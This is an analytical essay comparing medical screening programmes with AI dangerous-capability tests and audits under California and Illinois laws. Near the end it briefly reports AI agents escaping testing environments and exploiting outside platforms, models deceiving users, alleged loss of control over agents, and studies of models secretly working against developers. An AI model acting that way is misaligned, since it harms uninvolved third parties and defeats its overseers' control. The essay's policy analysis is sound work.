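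According to Radiology Business' *Patient files suit against whole-body MRI provider Prenuvo*, the complaint alleges that the images showed a 60% narrowing of an artery on the right side of the brain, where the stroke later occurred, and that Weiner described the brain's blood vessels as normal. Clifford says doctors could have treated the narrowing and prevented the stroke. Prenuvo denies the allegations. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *A $2,500 full body scan said he was healthy* reports that the company's consent form warned that no test can detect every condition. The warning may not help Prenuvo much, because Clifford alleges that the scan did capture the problem and the radiologist overlooked it.

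The court has so far ruled only on where the case will be heard and whether California law applies. Prenuvo first tried to move the dispute to private arbitration and failed. It then asked the court to apply California law, which caps malpractice damages, because its contract with Clifford named that state's law. On 19 December 2025 a New York judge refused. He held that the clause covered only the breach of contract claim against one Prenuvo company, not the malpractice and negligence claims (Radiology Business' *Whole-body MRI provider Prenuvo loses bid to limit damages*). That decision let the case go forward in New York without the cap. As of January 2026, no court had decided whether Weiner missed anything or whether treatment would have prevented the stroke.

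If Clifford had gone to his family doctor instead and the doctor had not ordered a scan, he would have had almost no case after the stroke, since no major medical society recommends scanning a healthy man of his age. But once a company sells him a scan, someone has to read it competently. Ordering a PSA test can protect a family doctor against lawsuits, whereas each scan exposes Prenuvo to another possible lawsuit, and a radiologist checking everything from the brain to the thighs has many chances to miss something.

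This risk won't necessarily lead the company to sell fewer scans. In the earlier invented example, claims over mishandled results cost a doctor $25 per test. If whole-body scans were ten times as risky, the cost would be $250, a tenth of Prenuvo's price. A cheaper way to reduce the risk is to report every doubtful spot and advise the customer to have it checked. That protects the radiologist but causes more false alarms. It also passes some of the legal risk to the customer's family doctor, who may be sued for not following up a finding from a scan he or she never ordered.

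### The buyers' case, and who else pays

People spend their own money on many things with no proven benefit, and Davenport and Reeder agree that they have a right to buy these scans. Some buyers are glad they did. Kierans and colleagues describe a patient without symptoms whose first scan showed a 2.1 cm lump in a kidney. The patient put off further tests, and a scan a year later showed the lump had grown to 3.6 cm. Surgeons removed it and confirmed that it was cancer. Growth that fast makes overdiagnosis less likely, so this patient may well have benefited. The same review describes a 38-year-old whose scan suggested a stomach tumour. It took a CT scan, an endoscopy and a biopsy to show that it was harmless pancreatic tissue in an unusual place.

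Many buyers mainly want reassurance. Guniganti says people like to know that they are doing everything possible. But nine in ten of the first 160 or so patients at her hospital had some finding, and about three in ten needed follow-up. Kierans and colleagues retell the story of a woman who received her report online at 8.30 in the evening and saw that it mentioned an aneurysm in the artery to her spleen. She couldn't reach anyone to explain it, read that it might burst, and drove to an emergency room in a panic. Most such alarms turn out to be false. *Long-Term Psychosocial Consequences of Whole-Body Magnetic Resonance Imaging* (Korbmacher-Böttcher, Bamberg and colleagues, 2022) cites British research in which only about one in five potentially serious findings led to a serious diagnosis. Even a harmless finding can make life insurance more expensive or harder to get.

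An informed adult can accept those risks. The argument that people pay for the scans themselves is weaker, because other people pay for much of the follow-up care. In the German study, people who had the MRI had average outpatient costs of €2,839 over two years, compared with €2,547 for those who did not. The €292 gap may overstate the scan's effect, since people who volunteer for a scan may also visit doctors more often. Costs were higher even for those with no reported finding, which fits that explanation, although Kierans and colleagues think the scan itself made people seek more care. Manjiri Dighe, a radiologist at the University of Washington, told RSNA that patients come to her hospital for follow-up imaging at their insurers' expense, and may take appointments from people who urgently need an MRI for cancer treatment.

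These costs would be worth paying if enough people benefited. Kierans and colleagues estimate how many that would have to be. They assume that a person whose cancer is found earlier gains 3.83 years of healthy life, and that a year of healthy life is worth $100,000. The scans then pay for themselves if:

**share of people who benefit ≥ (price of scan + follow-up cost) / (3.83 × $100,000)**

With a $1,000 scan and $300 of follow-up, about one person in 300 has to benefit. If scans find cancer in 1.57% of people, early detection must make that much difference for roughly a fifth of those cancers. At Prenuvo's price of $2,499, the share rises to nearly half. The figure of 3.83 years comes from research on multi-cancer blood tests, and Kierans and colleagues concede that it is probably too high for MRI, which tends to find larger tumours. The formula also leaves out the harm to people treated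 for cancers that would never have caused them problems.

A false alarm currently costs the companies very little. If they had to pay for the follow-up tests themselves, as Kaiser Permanente does, they would have a reason to scan only the people most likely to benefit and to stop reporting findings that don't matter.

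## Where screening was withdrawn or cut back

The CT clinics of the early 2000s closed when customers stopped paying. A test that a government or insurer pays for can continue much longer, until officials end it or doctors lose faith in it. Japanese officials ended a urine test for babies soon after two foreign trials found that it saved no lives. South Koreans cut back on thyroid scans without being ordered to. American doctors did fewer PSA tests after the Task Force advised against them in 2012, but the panel softened its advice in 2018 and testing rose again.

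### Japan's urine test for babies

Neuroblastoma, a childhood cancer of immature nerve cells, once looked ideal for screening. *Screening for Neuroblastoma Using Urinary Catecholamines* (Woods, 2021) reports that about 90% of patients have raised levels of certain chemicals in their urine, and that doctors cure about 90% of children diagnosed before 18 months. Doctors in Kyoto began testing six-month-old babies in 1973, and the Japanese government made the programme national in the mid-1980s.

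Katanoda (2016), in *Neuroblastoma Mass Screening*, recounts that survival among Kyoto's neuroblastoma patients rose from 17.1% to 72.2% after screening began. But many neuroblastomas in babies disappear without treatment, and the test found these along with the dangerous ones, which raised the survival rate. Testing Treatments' *Lessons from neuroblastoma screening* adds that researchers had counted survival from diagnosis instead of from birth, so earlier diagnosis also made survival look longer. Katanoda thinks the figures must have encouraged paediatricians who had watched many children die. He also concedes that a study of deaths in one city might have been too small to give an answer even after decades, because fewer than 100 children a year died of the disease in all of Japan.

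By 2001 about 90% of families took part in neuroblastoma screening. The test reassured parents and gave paediatricians a way to act against a frightening disease, using a method that Japanese doctors had invented. Hospitals probably earned little from it. *Results of Neuroblastoma Screening in Sapporo in 2003*, by Hanai, Abe and colleagues, reports that the test found about one case in every 4,400 babies there.

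Some North American doctors wanted to start screening newborns at once. Researchers in Quebec and Germany instead offered the test in some regions and compared them with regions that did not have it. Woods, who worked on the Quebec trial, gives most of these figures:

| | Quebec | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Children born | 1989–1994 | 1994–1999 |
| Age at testing | 3 weeks and 6 months | about 1 year |
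| Share of families who took part | 91%, then 74% | 61% |
| Neuroblastoma cases | 118 (54.5 expected) | about double |
| Deaths per 100,000 children, screened regions | 4.8 | 3.5 |
| Deaths per 100,000 children, other regions | 3.3 to 5.3 | 3.8 |

Neither trial assigned children to screening at random, so differences between regions could have affected the results. But the two teams tested children at different ages and in different countries, and both found twice as many cancers with screening and no fewer deaths.

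The German researchers also estimated how many children they had harmed. They found neuroblastoma in 149 of nearly 1.5 million children tested. *Neuroblastoma screening at one year of age* (Schilling, Spix and colleagues, 2002) estimates that 7 per 100,000 were overdiagnosed, or about 103 of the 149. Three of the 149 died, all from complications of treatment, according to Science News' *No benefit from screening*. The test missed another 55 children with neuroblastoma, and 14 of them died. Woods explains that the deadliest tumours grow too fast for screening to catch, do not release the chemicals the test detects, or resist treatment even when they are small.

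Both trials appeared in 2002. In May 2003 Japan's health ministry set up a committee to reconsider the programme, and three months later the committee recommended halting it. Most municipalities stopped within a year.

The committee did this although some Japanese evidence favoured the test. A study funded by the ministry had found 72% fewer neuroblastoma deaths among screened children than among unscreened children. But only 10% of children had not been screened, and their families may have differed in other ways. The researchers planned to check whether the unscreened children also died more often from other causes, but the ministry refused them access to the death certificates. More deaths from other causes would have suggested that screening was not the reason for the gap.

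The best record of what happened next comes from Osaka, where Ioka, Inoue and colleagues (2016), in *Effects of the Cessation of Mass Screening for Neuroblastoma*, used the local cancer registry. The rates are per million children per year:

| | 1975–79, before screening | 1990–94 | 2000–04 | 2005–09, after the halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New cases, under age 1 | 27.7 | 220.6 | 139.3 | 27.5 |
| New cases, ages 1–4 | 16.7 | 18.3 | 22.2 | 26.4 |
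| Deaths, under age 15 | 4.0 | 4.6 | 2.7 | 2.7 |

Neuroblastoma diagnoses in babies rose eightfold and then returned to their original level, while the overall death rate did not rise after screening ended. Ioka and colleagues attribute the earlier fall in deaths to better treatment, since survival kept improving after screening ended. For Japan as a whole, Katanoda, Hayashi and colleagues (2009), in *Secular Trends in Neuroblastoma Mortality*, counted childhood deaths from adrenal cancer, nearly all of which are from neuroblastoma. They found 118 in 2001–03 and 123 in 2004–06, not a significant change, though many of the children in the later period had been born early enough to be screened.

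Defenders of the programme can still cite some evidence. In Osaka, deaths at ages 1 to 4 rose from 6.0 to 7.7 per million after the halt. That could easily be chance, since only 14 children under 15 died of the disease there in those five years. Yoneda, Tajiri and colleagues (2016), in *Incidence of stage IV neuroblastoma patients 2-5 years of age was increased*, reported more advanced cases among young children across Japan. Hiroshima University (2008) announced research suggesting that some harmless tumours turn into deadly ones, in which case removing them early could save lives. But the Quebec and German trials did not find fewer advanced cancers, as they should have if screening prevented many of them.

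Better monitoring might have settled the matter. The committee had required accurate records of cases and deaths as a condition of the halt, but the government funded a later project, led by Tomoko Iehara, for only one year, and it produced no statistical analysis.

Neuroblastoma screening continued in parts of Japan. Sapporo kept a version for 14-month-olds. *Results of mass screening for neuroblastoma in 18-month-old infants in Osaka area* reports that public health centres in Osaka prefecture tested 142,423 children at 18 months between 2004 and 2017 and found 14 cancers, two of them high-risk, or about one high-risk cancer for every 71,000 children tested. There was no comparison group, so nobody knows whether finding the high-risk cancers early helped.

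### Thyroid scans in South Korea

South Korea's government launched a national cancer screening programme in 1999 but left out thyroid cancer. Clinics offered thyroid scans anyway, because ultrasound was cheap and easy to add to a check-up. In a 2014 survey of 2,270 women, a quarter had had a thyroid scan, according to *Role of breast cancer screening in the overdiagnosis of thyroid cancer*. Women who had breast ultrasound were especially likely to have had one too. Clinics earned a fee for the scan, and surgeons gained patients.

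Thyroid cancer diagnoses in South Korea rose from 6.9 per 100,000 people in 2000 to 71.3 in 2013, while the death rate was about 0.5 per 100,000, according to *Thyroid fine-needle aspiration biopsy positively correlates with increased diagnosis of thyroid cancer*. More than 40,000 Koreans were diagnosed in 2011. Nobody had run a randomised trial, so the evidence against the scans came from these national figures and from patients living with the effects of surgery.

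In 2014 a group of Korean doctors publicly warned against scanning healthy people for thyroid cancer. *Decreasing trends in thyroid cancer incidence in South Korea* reports that overdiagnosis had been a minor issue in Korean medicine until then, and that most doctors who treated thyroid cancer saw no evidence against screening. The warning drew wide press coverage, and surgeons did fewer thyroid operations afterwards.

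Diagnoses peaked in 2012 and began falling in almost every age group in 2012–13, before the doctors' warning. Something else must have started the decline, perhaps earlier press reports or a growing reluctance to biopsy tiny lumps. The warning may have made the fall steeper and helped it last. Diagnoses dropped sharply until 2015 and stayed at the lower level until at least 2018, according to *Thyroid cancer-specific mortality during 2005–2018 in Korea, aftermath of the overdiagnosis issue*.

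The same study found that the death rate from thyroid cancer among its 434,228 patients was lowest in 2013 and then rose significantly, and its researchers asked whether doctors were now overlooking dangerous cases. But a death rate among patients can rise without any extra deaths, because when doctors stop diagnosing harmless cancers, the remaining patients are sicker on average. Screening inflates survival rates through the opposite effect, by adding patients with harmless cancers. Deaths per head of population would be a better guide. Diagnoses of anaplastic thyroid cancer, the deadliest kind, hardly changed while other diagnoses rose and fell, which suggests that most of the extra cancers were harmless.

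### PSA tests in the United States

The Task Force has changed its advice on PSA screening several times:

| Year | Advice |
|---|---|
| 1996 | Against routine screening |
| 2002 | Too little evidence to judge |
| 2008 | Against screening from age 75; too little evidence for younger men |
| 2012 | Against screening at any age (D) |
| 2018 | Individual decision at 55 to 69 (C); against screening from 70 (D) |

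When the Task Force gave its D grade in 2012, the European trial had found that screening reduced prostate cancer deaths, but the American trial had not. Most men whose cancers were detected had surgery or radiation, which often left them impotent or incontinent. The Task Force accepted that screening might help some men but did not think the benefit outweighed these harms.

Few other organisations went as far. According to *Use of the prostate‐specific antigen test in the U.S*, the urologists' association and the American College of Physicians both disagreed with a D grade for men of every age, although both advised against routine tests from age 70. So doctors did dissent over PSA testing, but mostly to argue for reducing it rather than ending it.

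Testing still fell. *Prostate Cancer Screening Trends After United States Preventative Services Task Force Guidelines* reports that the number of screening tests at one institution, whose patients were mostly Black or Hispanic, dropped from 3,307 in 2008 to 1,234 in 2014, though some of that drop may have come before the D grade. *Association of the USPSTF Grade D Recommendation Against Prostate-Specific Antigen Screening* reports that doctors elsewhere also ordered fewer PSA tests and biopsies and diagnosed fewer cancers. After the Merenstein verdict, many doctors had expected fear of lawsuits to keep everyone testing. The D grade may have reduced that fear, because doctors who skipped the test could now cite the national panel's advice.

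In 2018 the panel changed its grade to a C for men aged 55 to 69. Longer follow-up of trial participants had made the panel more certain that screening prevents some deaths and stops some cancers from spreading, according to Clinical Advisor's *Screening for Prostate Cancer*. Doctors had also begun to monitor more low-risk cancers instead of treating them at once. The blood test was the same, but its decision value had risen because doctors were making better use of the result.

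Many patients and urologists think the reversal proves that the D grade was a mistake. ZERO Prostate Cancer, a patient group, says the advice of 2008 and 2012 led to deaths, particularly among Black men, who have a higher risk of aggressive disease. An association of urology practices said in 2018 that the new advice still did not go far enough. The critics' best evidence is that, after testing fell, doctors found more cancers that had already spread. *Prostate Cancer Incidence and Mortality* cites modelling that put the increase in such diagnoses at 44% to 60% within five years of the D grade, and notes that the long decline in prostate cancer deaths had levelled off.

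The defenders are probably right that a D for every man was too sweeping. A man in his late fifties who would have chosen the test after hearing the risks may have missed a chance to catch a dangerous cancer. But the figures do not show how many deaths the advice caused, because changes in testing affect deaths slowly, newer scans may reveal small tumours that older ones missed, and treatment was changing too. The figures also leave out the men who avoided needless surgery in the same years. The panel also had to judge PSA testing as doctors practised it in 2012, when a positive result often led to an operation.

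Lin (2023), a family doctor, argued in the blog post *Task Force to Revisit Prostate Cancer Screening Recommendations* that the panel had reversed its advice on limited new data. Lin also pointed out that men with localised cancers who had immediate surgery or radiotherapy were no more likely to be alive after 15 years than men whose doctors monitored them. Screening is therefore safer, since many men can avoid treatment, but it is also less clear what early detection achieves for them.

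The American Cancer Society endorsed prostate cancer testing in November 2026. It now recommends a test every two years for men at average risk, and yearly tests from 45 for Black men and men with a strong family history. It no longer recommends screening at 75 and discourages it from 80, according to CBS News' *Regular prostate cancer screening recommended under new American Cancer Society guidelines*. Robert Smith, who helped write the guideline, told Bankhead in *Major Change to Prostate Cancer Screening Guidelines* that the Task Force did not have the European trial's 2025 results, which showed that the reduction in deaths had lasted. HealthDay notes that several people who wrote the guideline disclosed ties to drug companies.

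The Task Force began its own revision with a draft research plan in October 2023, but its 2018 advice still stands. Kennedy's new appointees may complete the revision. American doctors ordered more PSA tests after 2018 and fewer after 2020, according to research cited in *Prostate cancer temporal and regional trends in Brazil*. The pandemic probably explains much of the fall, and testing will rise again if doctors follow the cancer society's new advice.

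### What made the difference

| | Japan | South Korea | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single public decision-maker | Health ministry | None | None; the Task Force advises |
| Evidence against the test | Two controlled trials | National figures, harm from surgery | Conflicting trials, harm from treatment |
| Doctors who broke ranks | Some, over tumours that vanish untreated | A group who went public in 2014 | Many, though urologists mostly defended the test |
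| Survivors' groups | No major campaign known | No major campaign known | Strong |
| Outcome | Almost complete halt | Large fall that lasted | Fall, then partial recovery |

How completely a test disappears seems to depend mostly on whether a single decision-maker controls it. After Japan's ministry ended the national programme, few parents who wanted the test at six months could get it, whereas an American who wanted a PSA test in 2013 could still ask his doctor for one. Central control has let British ministers refuse a national prostate programme despite a strong campaign for one. But a powerful decision-maker can also keep a test going, as Congress did with mammograms in 2009.

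South Koreans cut back on thyroid cancer screening without a trial or an official ban, after a visible tenfold rise in diagnoses and public statements from doctors about what the rise meant. But dissent among doctors is not enough by itself. American experts argued openly about mammograms in 2009, and screening fell only modestly.

The American case can't show how much influence survivors had. Campaigners wanted the D grade changed, and the Task Force changed it to a C, but the trial evidence and the treatment of low-risk cancers had also changed. The Task Force might have made the same decision without hearing from any survivors. In Japan, the trials were negative and there was no strong campaign, so it is equally hard to say which of these made the halt so easy.

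With three cases and at least four possible causes, several explanations fit equally well. Testing fell in all three cases, so they cannot show how often testing continues unchanged after bad news about a test. Companies kept selling neck artery scans from buses despite a D grade, and a fair comparison would have to include many such tests.

Nobody appears to have measured how often screening ends after negative evidence, so it is unclear whether Japan's quick halt was typical or a rare exception. Researchers have reviewed the wider problem of low-value care. Niven, Mrklas and colleagues (2015), in *Towards understanding the de-adoption of low-value clinical practices*, noted that such care is common and that nobody knew the best way to end it. Kien, Daxenbichler and colleagues (2024), in *Effectiveness of de-implementation of low-value healthcare practices*, brought together later reviews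 of attempts to reduce it. Studies of deliberate attempts leave out tests that nobody tried to stop and tests that fell out of use on their own, as thyroid scans partly did. *De-implementing low-value care in cancer care delivery*, for instance, excluded any study without an active effort to cut back. To measure how often screening ends, researchers would have to list every screening test that failed a good trial and follow its use for years afterwards.

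## Who gains from AI tests whatever they show

AI developers test their models for dangerous abilities, and politicians increasingly want outsiders to check the results. The tests are too new for us to know whether anyone would stop a useless one, as Japan's health ministry did with its urine test for babies. But we can already see who would gain from continuing such a test.

### Who runs the tests, and who pays

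A dangerous-capability test measures whether an AI model could help cause severe harm, for example in a cyberattack or weapons development. Testers set the model tasks in the relevant field and score what it produces. Leicht's *The AI Eval Political Economy* distinguishes these tests from propensity tests, which measure what a model is likely to do. A model might be able to break into a bank's computers but almost never try.

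In an AI audit, an outside party assesses a developer's models, its safety controls or its compliance with the law. Auditors may run their own tests, but they can also complete an audit just by reading documents and interviewing staff.

Developers have a lot of control over who examines their models. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) slightly overstates this control when it says that claims about AI safety still rest entirely on tests by the companies or by outsiders they have picked. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, tested four chatbots in 2026 without telling their developers, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test*. But outsiders who work in secret can only test products already on sale.

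Evaluators who want more access need the developer to invite them. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Apollo Research will study whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would catch them. METR will assess OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own tests, and Goodfire will help its researchers analyse models during training. Depending on the task, these "embedded" evaluators can see unreleased models, source code and training data.

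Outside testers get their money from developers' fees, governments, and donors who worry about AI. Leicht credits the donors with keeping the early evaluators going, because commercial customers would not pay for tests of distant risks.

### What SB 813 offers a developer that is sued

Like a doctor, a developer has reason to test when the decision value it cares about, plus cover value and income, exceeds the cost. California's SB 813, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, shows how much the cover value can depend on a few words. Its author, Senator Jerry McNerney, originally wanted private organisations, designated by the state's attorney general, to certify AI models. Certified developers would have had strong protection against lawsuits, which legislators weakened in later versions:

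| Version of SB 813 | Effect in a lawsuit over harm |
|---|---|
| March 2025 | Immunity for developers of certified models |
| May 2025 | Court presumes that a certified developer took reasonable care, unless the injured person shows otherwise |
| June 2026 | No protection |
| September 2026, as signed | The fact that an audit took place is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case |

The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) described the protection in the March draft as "civil immunity". Pillsbury, a law firm, called it an affirmative defence, meaning a developer could defeat a claim by proving it held a certificate, even if its model had caused the harm. The defence covered personal injury and property damage but not intentional misconduct. The presumption of reasonable care appears in the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). The final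 wording came from a committee amendment in July 2026, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026).

Some invented numbers show how far the protection shrank. Suppose a developer has a 2% chance each year of facing a lawsuit that would cost it $500 million if it lost, and that it would lose half the time. Its expected loss is

**0.02 × 0.5 × $500 million = $5 million a year**

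If an affirmative defence saved the developer in nine out of ten of the cases it would otherwise lose, a certificate would be worth $4.5 million a year. Now suppose that evidence of a clean audit merely lowers the chance of losing from 50% to 45%. The audit is then worth $0.5 million. And if the auditor found a serious problem that the developer ignored, the chance of losing might rise to 70%, so that the audit costs the developer $2 million. If q is the probability of such a finding, the audit's legal value in millions of dollars is

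**0.5 × (1 − q) − 2 × q = 0.5 − 2.5q**

This is positive only when q is below 20%, so under the signed law an audit protects a developer that is fairly confident of the outcome. A developer can become more confident by making its models safer and fixing what auditors find, but also by hiring a lenient auditor or asking a narrow question.

### Whether the findings would come out

The example assumes that a jury hears what the auditor found. But the text of the law in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) refers only to "the fact that an audit has been performed". A developer can say it was audited whether the report was excellent or damning.

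In a lawsuit, the injured person's lawyers would probably get the findings anyway, because they can demand relevant documents and a companion law, AB 1405, makes auditors keep their reports for at least ten years. Each report must include the results, remedies for any deficiencies, the limits of the audit, and whether the developer followed its own safety standards, according to a law firm's guide on Mondaq. A developer that tells a jury about its audit invites questions about any of these points.

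Still, most civil cases settle before a jury hears anything. A developer might also have its lawyers commission the most worrying tests and then claim the results are confidential legal advice. If nobody sues, the findings may never leave the company, because SB 813 doesn't require auditors to send them to the state. The auditors California designates under the law, called independent verification organisations, must report every year on their methods, funding and governance, but not on their findings.

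The audit may also reveal little about how dangerous a model is. Both laws define a covered audit as one that assesses the internal controls, processes or systems a developer needs in order to comply with state law. A company could have excellent controls and still build a model that helps people attack power stations.

No court has interpreted the clause, since the law takes effect only in January 2027 and the state hasn't yet identified the standards that auditors must follow. The guide on Mondaq calls the wording unclear but says courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor. It advises developers to document their decision about whether to have one, and investors to ask questions if a company has no audit record. If enough lawyers give this advice, audits will become customary even though SB 813 doesn't require them, and a developer without one will look careless, much like a doctor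 who skips a test that colleagues order.

Legislators had little to lose by supporting the bill, and the state Senate approved the final version by 37 votes to 0. As with free mammograms in 2009, legislators could show concern about a frightening problem by voting in favour, and this time nobody had to pay for the tests.

### Alarming results as advertising

AI developers can gain from a safety test whatever it shows, according to Leicht, who wrote when OpenAI's o1 model was new. A drug company would not advertise a failed safety test, but a report that an AI model could help someone attack computer networks also shows customers and investors that the model is very good with computers. If testers find nothing dangerous, the developer can call the model safe. Developers also have some influence over which results the public hears about, because they decide who gets access to a new model and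 what to feature in the documents they publish with it.

Journalists also favour dramatic results. Leicht points out that a headline about a model deceiving its users works almost as well whether the model did so in 1% of tests or 50%. Evaluators therefore have a reason to look for startling abilities instead of measuring how often a model misbehaves. A startling result may settle nothing, because people who already feared AI treat it as proof, while sceptics reply that the testers told the model to do it.

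Leicht offers no data on whether alarming test results attract customers, and such publicity is now riskier for developers than when he wrote, because a regulator might act on it. In November 2026 California's attorney general sued OpenAI, alleging that 80 incidents showed a loss of control over its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own. Newsom wants the power to shut down dangerous models.

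*AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor* (Abdu and Jacobs, 2026) argues that the problem starts with who designs the tests. The companies that make and sell AI also create many of the evaluations. They use these evaluations in marketing, offer them as a way to govern AI, and cite them in arguments about whether the industry needs regulation. In other industries, experts and affected groups first agree on a standard, and testers then check products against it. In AI, Abdu and Jacobs say, the tests came first and now stand in for standards that nobody has agreed on. A company can therefore choose the tests that suit it. GRAIL made a similar choice when it picked late-stage cancers as the main outcome of its trial, but its critics could at least point to an accepted alternative, counting deaths.

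Abdu and Jacobs rely largely on company statements and policy documents, so they are more convincing about how companies talk about tests than about whether the tests work. They also use an outdated example, quoting Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, telling senators that the science of testing AI was in its infancy, which they read as an argument for delaying regulation. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, Amodei called in June 2026 for compulsory outside testing and for the power to block unsafe models. Abdu and Jacobs mention that large companies sometimes favour complicated standards because smaller rivals struggle to meet them. That could be part of the appeal here, but Anthropic also proposed letting evaluators see its unredacted risk reports and publish their criticisms largely freely, which is a large concession if the proposal is meant only as cover.

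### Auditors who depend on the companies they audit

Rif Saurous, who works at METR, told a California Senate hearing in October 2026 that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies, because they want to be invited back. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports the remark. Losing one doctor's business makes little difference to a blood-testing laboratory, but an evaluator of the most advanced models has only a handful of possible clients and could lose much of its work if one left.

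SB 813 allows designated auditors to take money from the developer they assess, at reasonable market rates, provided that the payment doesn't depend on the result. But the developer still decides whether to hire the auditor again the next year, which gives the auditor a reason to please it.

AB 1405 also bars auditors from checking their own earlier work and from taking on an audit if a financial or personal interest would be likely to impair their objectivity. They may not assign anyone to an audit who was responsible for its subject at the same developer within the past 12 months. Legislators were more lenient about auditors going to work for developers. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) shows that an earlier version barred auditors from taking a job with a developer for 12 months after auditing it. The signed version bars them from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are taking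 part in the audit, so an auditor who hopes to work for the developer can wait until the report is finished.

There is good evidence from pollution auditing that it matters who chooses and pays the auditor. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories hired the auditors who measured their pollution, and these auditors regularly reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. In a two-year experiment, Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central fund and had others check their measurements. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories cut their pollution. The researchers changed several things at once, so it is hard to say how much each contributed. It is also easier to recheck a chimney reading than a judgement about whether an AI model is safe.

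The experts who advised Newsom in November 2026 recommended something similar. They suggested that the state consider assigning auditors to developers, and that it license auditors and revoke the licences of those who lack independence or expertise. They also proposed a surcharge on auditors' fees to fund CalCompute, a public computing project. CalCompute would then have an income that grows with the amount of auditing, whether or not the audits are useful.

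Shared donors create a different conflict of interest. Leicht notes that the same funders often support both evaluators and the policy groups that campaign for more evaluation, so the campaigners are in effect arguing for their sister organisations' income. GRAIL had a similar relationship with some of the groups that backed its Medicare bill. The money doesn't prove that anyone is insincere in either case. Leicht suggests that evaluators should become ordinary businesses with no policy mission, hired by governments or civil society groups.

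Public testers can come under political pressure. Staff at the US Commerce Department's AI centre, which is supposed to be independent, were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). The Health Secretary's dismissals at the Task Force also suggest that a government body can lose its independence even if it doesn't need the industry's money.

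### Audits that companies must have, or have promised

Illinois legislators went further than California's when they passed SB 315 in May 2026, a bill that Governor JB Pritzker indicated he would sign. It requires large AI developers with revenue above $500 million to hire an independent auditor every year. In November, Newsom's advisers proposed compulsory audits for California as well:

| | Does a developer need an audit? | Who chooses the auditor? | Who gets the findings? |
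|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 813 and AB 1405 | No | The developer | The developer |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Yes, every year | The developer | State officials can see the report; the public gets a summary |
| California, November proposals | Yes, throughout development and use | Possibly the state | Regulators, without redactions |

The table's information on Illinois comes from the Assembly committee's analysis. Its information on the November proposals comes from CalMatters, Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) and UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. The proposals have no legal force yet. Saxena reports in *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days* that Newsom said in late November his administration had drafted a bill and wanted legislators to pass it within 30 days, before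 he left office.

A compulsory audit prevents a developer from choosing not to look for problems, but the Illinois audit has a limited purpose. The law requires a developer to write and follow its own plan for managing catastrophic risks, and the auditor reports on whether the developer has substantially complied with the law. A developer could pass by following a weak plan. The auditor must also describe any important deviations and assess the company's internal controls, which could reveal that the company isn't following its plan.

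Nationally, companies have made promises instead. OpenAI said its agreements with the four evaluators would help it meet its commitment to independent assessment under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026. The accord is voluntary, so nobody can sue a company for breaking it. OpenAI announced the agreements in the same week that California sued it, so cover is an obvious motive. But a company that wanted only cover could have hired someone just to review its policies. Goodfire's work looks least like a ritual, because it is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who can use the results to correct a model during training.

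### Audit as ritual and symbolic compliance

Scholars described audits as rituals long before anyone audited an AI model. *The Audit Society: Rituals of Verification* (1997), by Michael Power, a professor of accounting at the London School of Economics, describes how auditing in Britain spread during the 1980s and 1990s from company accounts to hospitals, universities and environmental management. Power argued that auditors often cannot judge the quality of the work itself, so they check whether the organisation has a system for controlling it. The organisation then builds systems that are easy to audit. The results reassure outsiders, who usually demand more auditing when an audit misses a disaster.

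California's definition of a covered audit fits this description closely because it focuses on internal controls. Power drew on history, official documents and examples from many fields, but he did not compare audited organisations with similar unaudited ones. His work therefore shows how auditing can become a ritual, but not how often it does.

Lauren Edelman, a sociologist at the University of California, Berkeley, studied how American employers responded to laws against discrimination. The laws did not specify what employers had to do, and many responded with what Edelman called symbolic compliance. They adopted anti-discrimination policies and grievance procedures, which looked like compliance whether or not they changed how managers treated people.

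Edelman also tested whether judges accepted these symbolic procedures. In 2011 she and her colleagues published an analysis of 1,024 federal court decisions on employment discrimination, chosen at random from the years 1965 to 1999. Over time, judges became more likely to infer from the existence of such procedures that an employer had not discriminated, without asking whether the procedures worked. Edelman and her colleagues described three steps: judges mention a procedure, then treat it as relevant, and finally defer to it.

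SB 813 puts AI audits at the middle step by law. The words "not conclusive" should discourage judges from going further, and a judge in an AI case may have a detailed audit report to read, which most employers' grievance procedures did not provide. Edelman's evidence is also limited, because court decisions leave out the many disputes that settle, and some of the procedures that judges trusted may have worked. But her evidence is the best reason to worry about a clause that mentions only whether an audit was performed.

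### Why a developer might prefer not to test

A test can also create legal trouble for the developer. If its own staff write that a model can break into corporate networks, and the model later does so, the injured company's lawyers will use the document to show that the developer knew. A developer that never ran the test can say it didn't know. Similarly, the lawsuit against Prenuvo over Sean Clifford's stroke depends on a scan that he could have gone without.

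A developer that risks ruin by looking for problems may stop looking. The best argument for the immunity in the 2025 draft of SB 813 is that it would have removed that risk. But immunity would also have made the certificate valuable to developers that learned nothing from it. The signed law reduces that danger but gives cautious developers little encouragement to test. Compulsory audits only partly avoid this trade-off, because a developer can still avoid writing down its worst suspicions.

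Tests can also cause damage directly. Random Lengths News refers to dozens of recent incidents in which AI models escaped from testing environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. Unlike a patient who has a needless biopsy after agreeing to be screened, the owners of those platforms had not agreed to any test.

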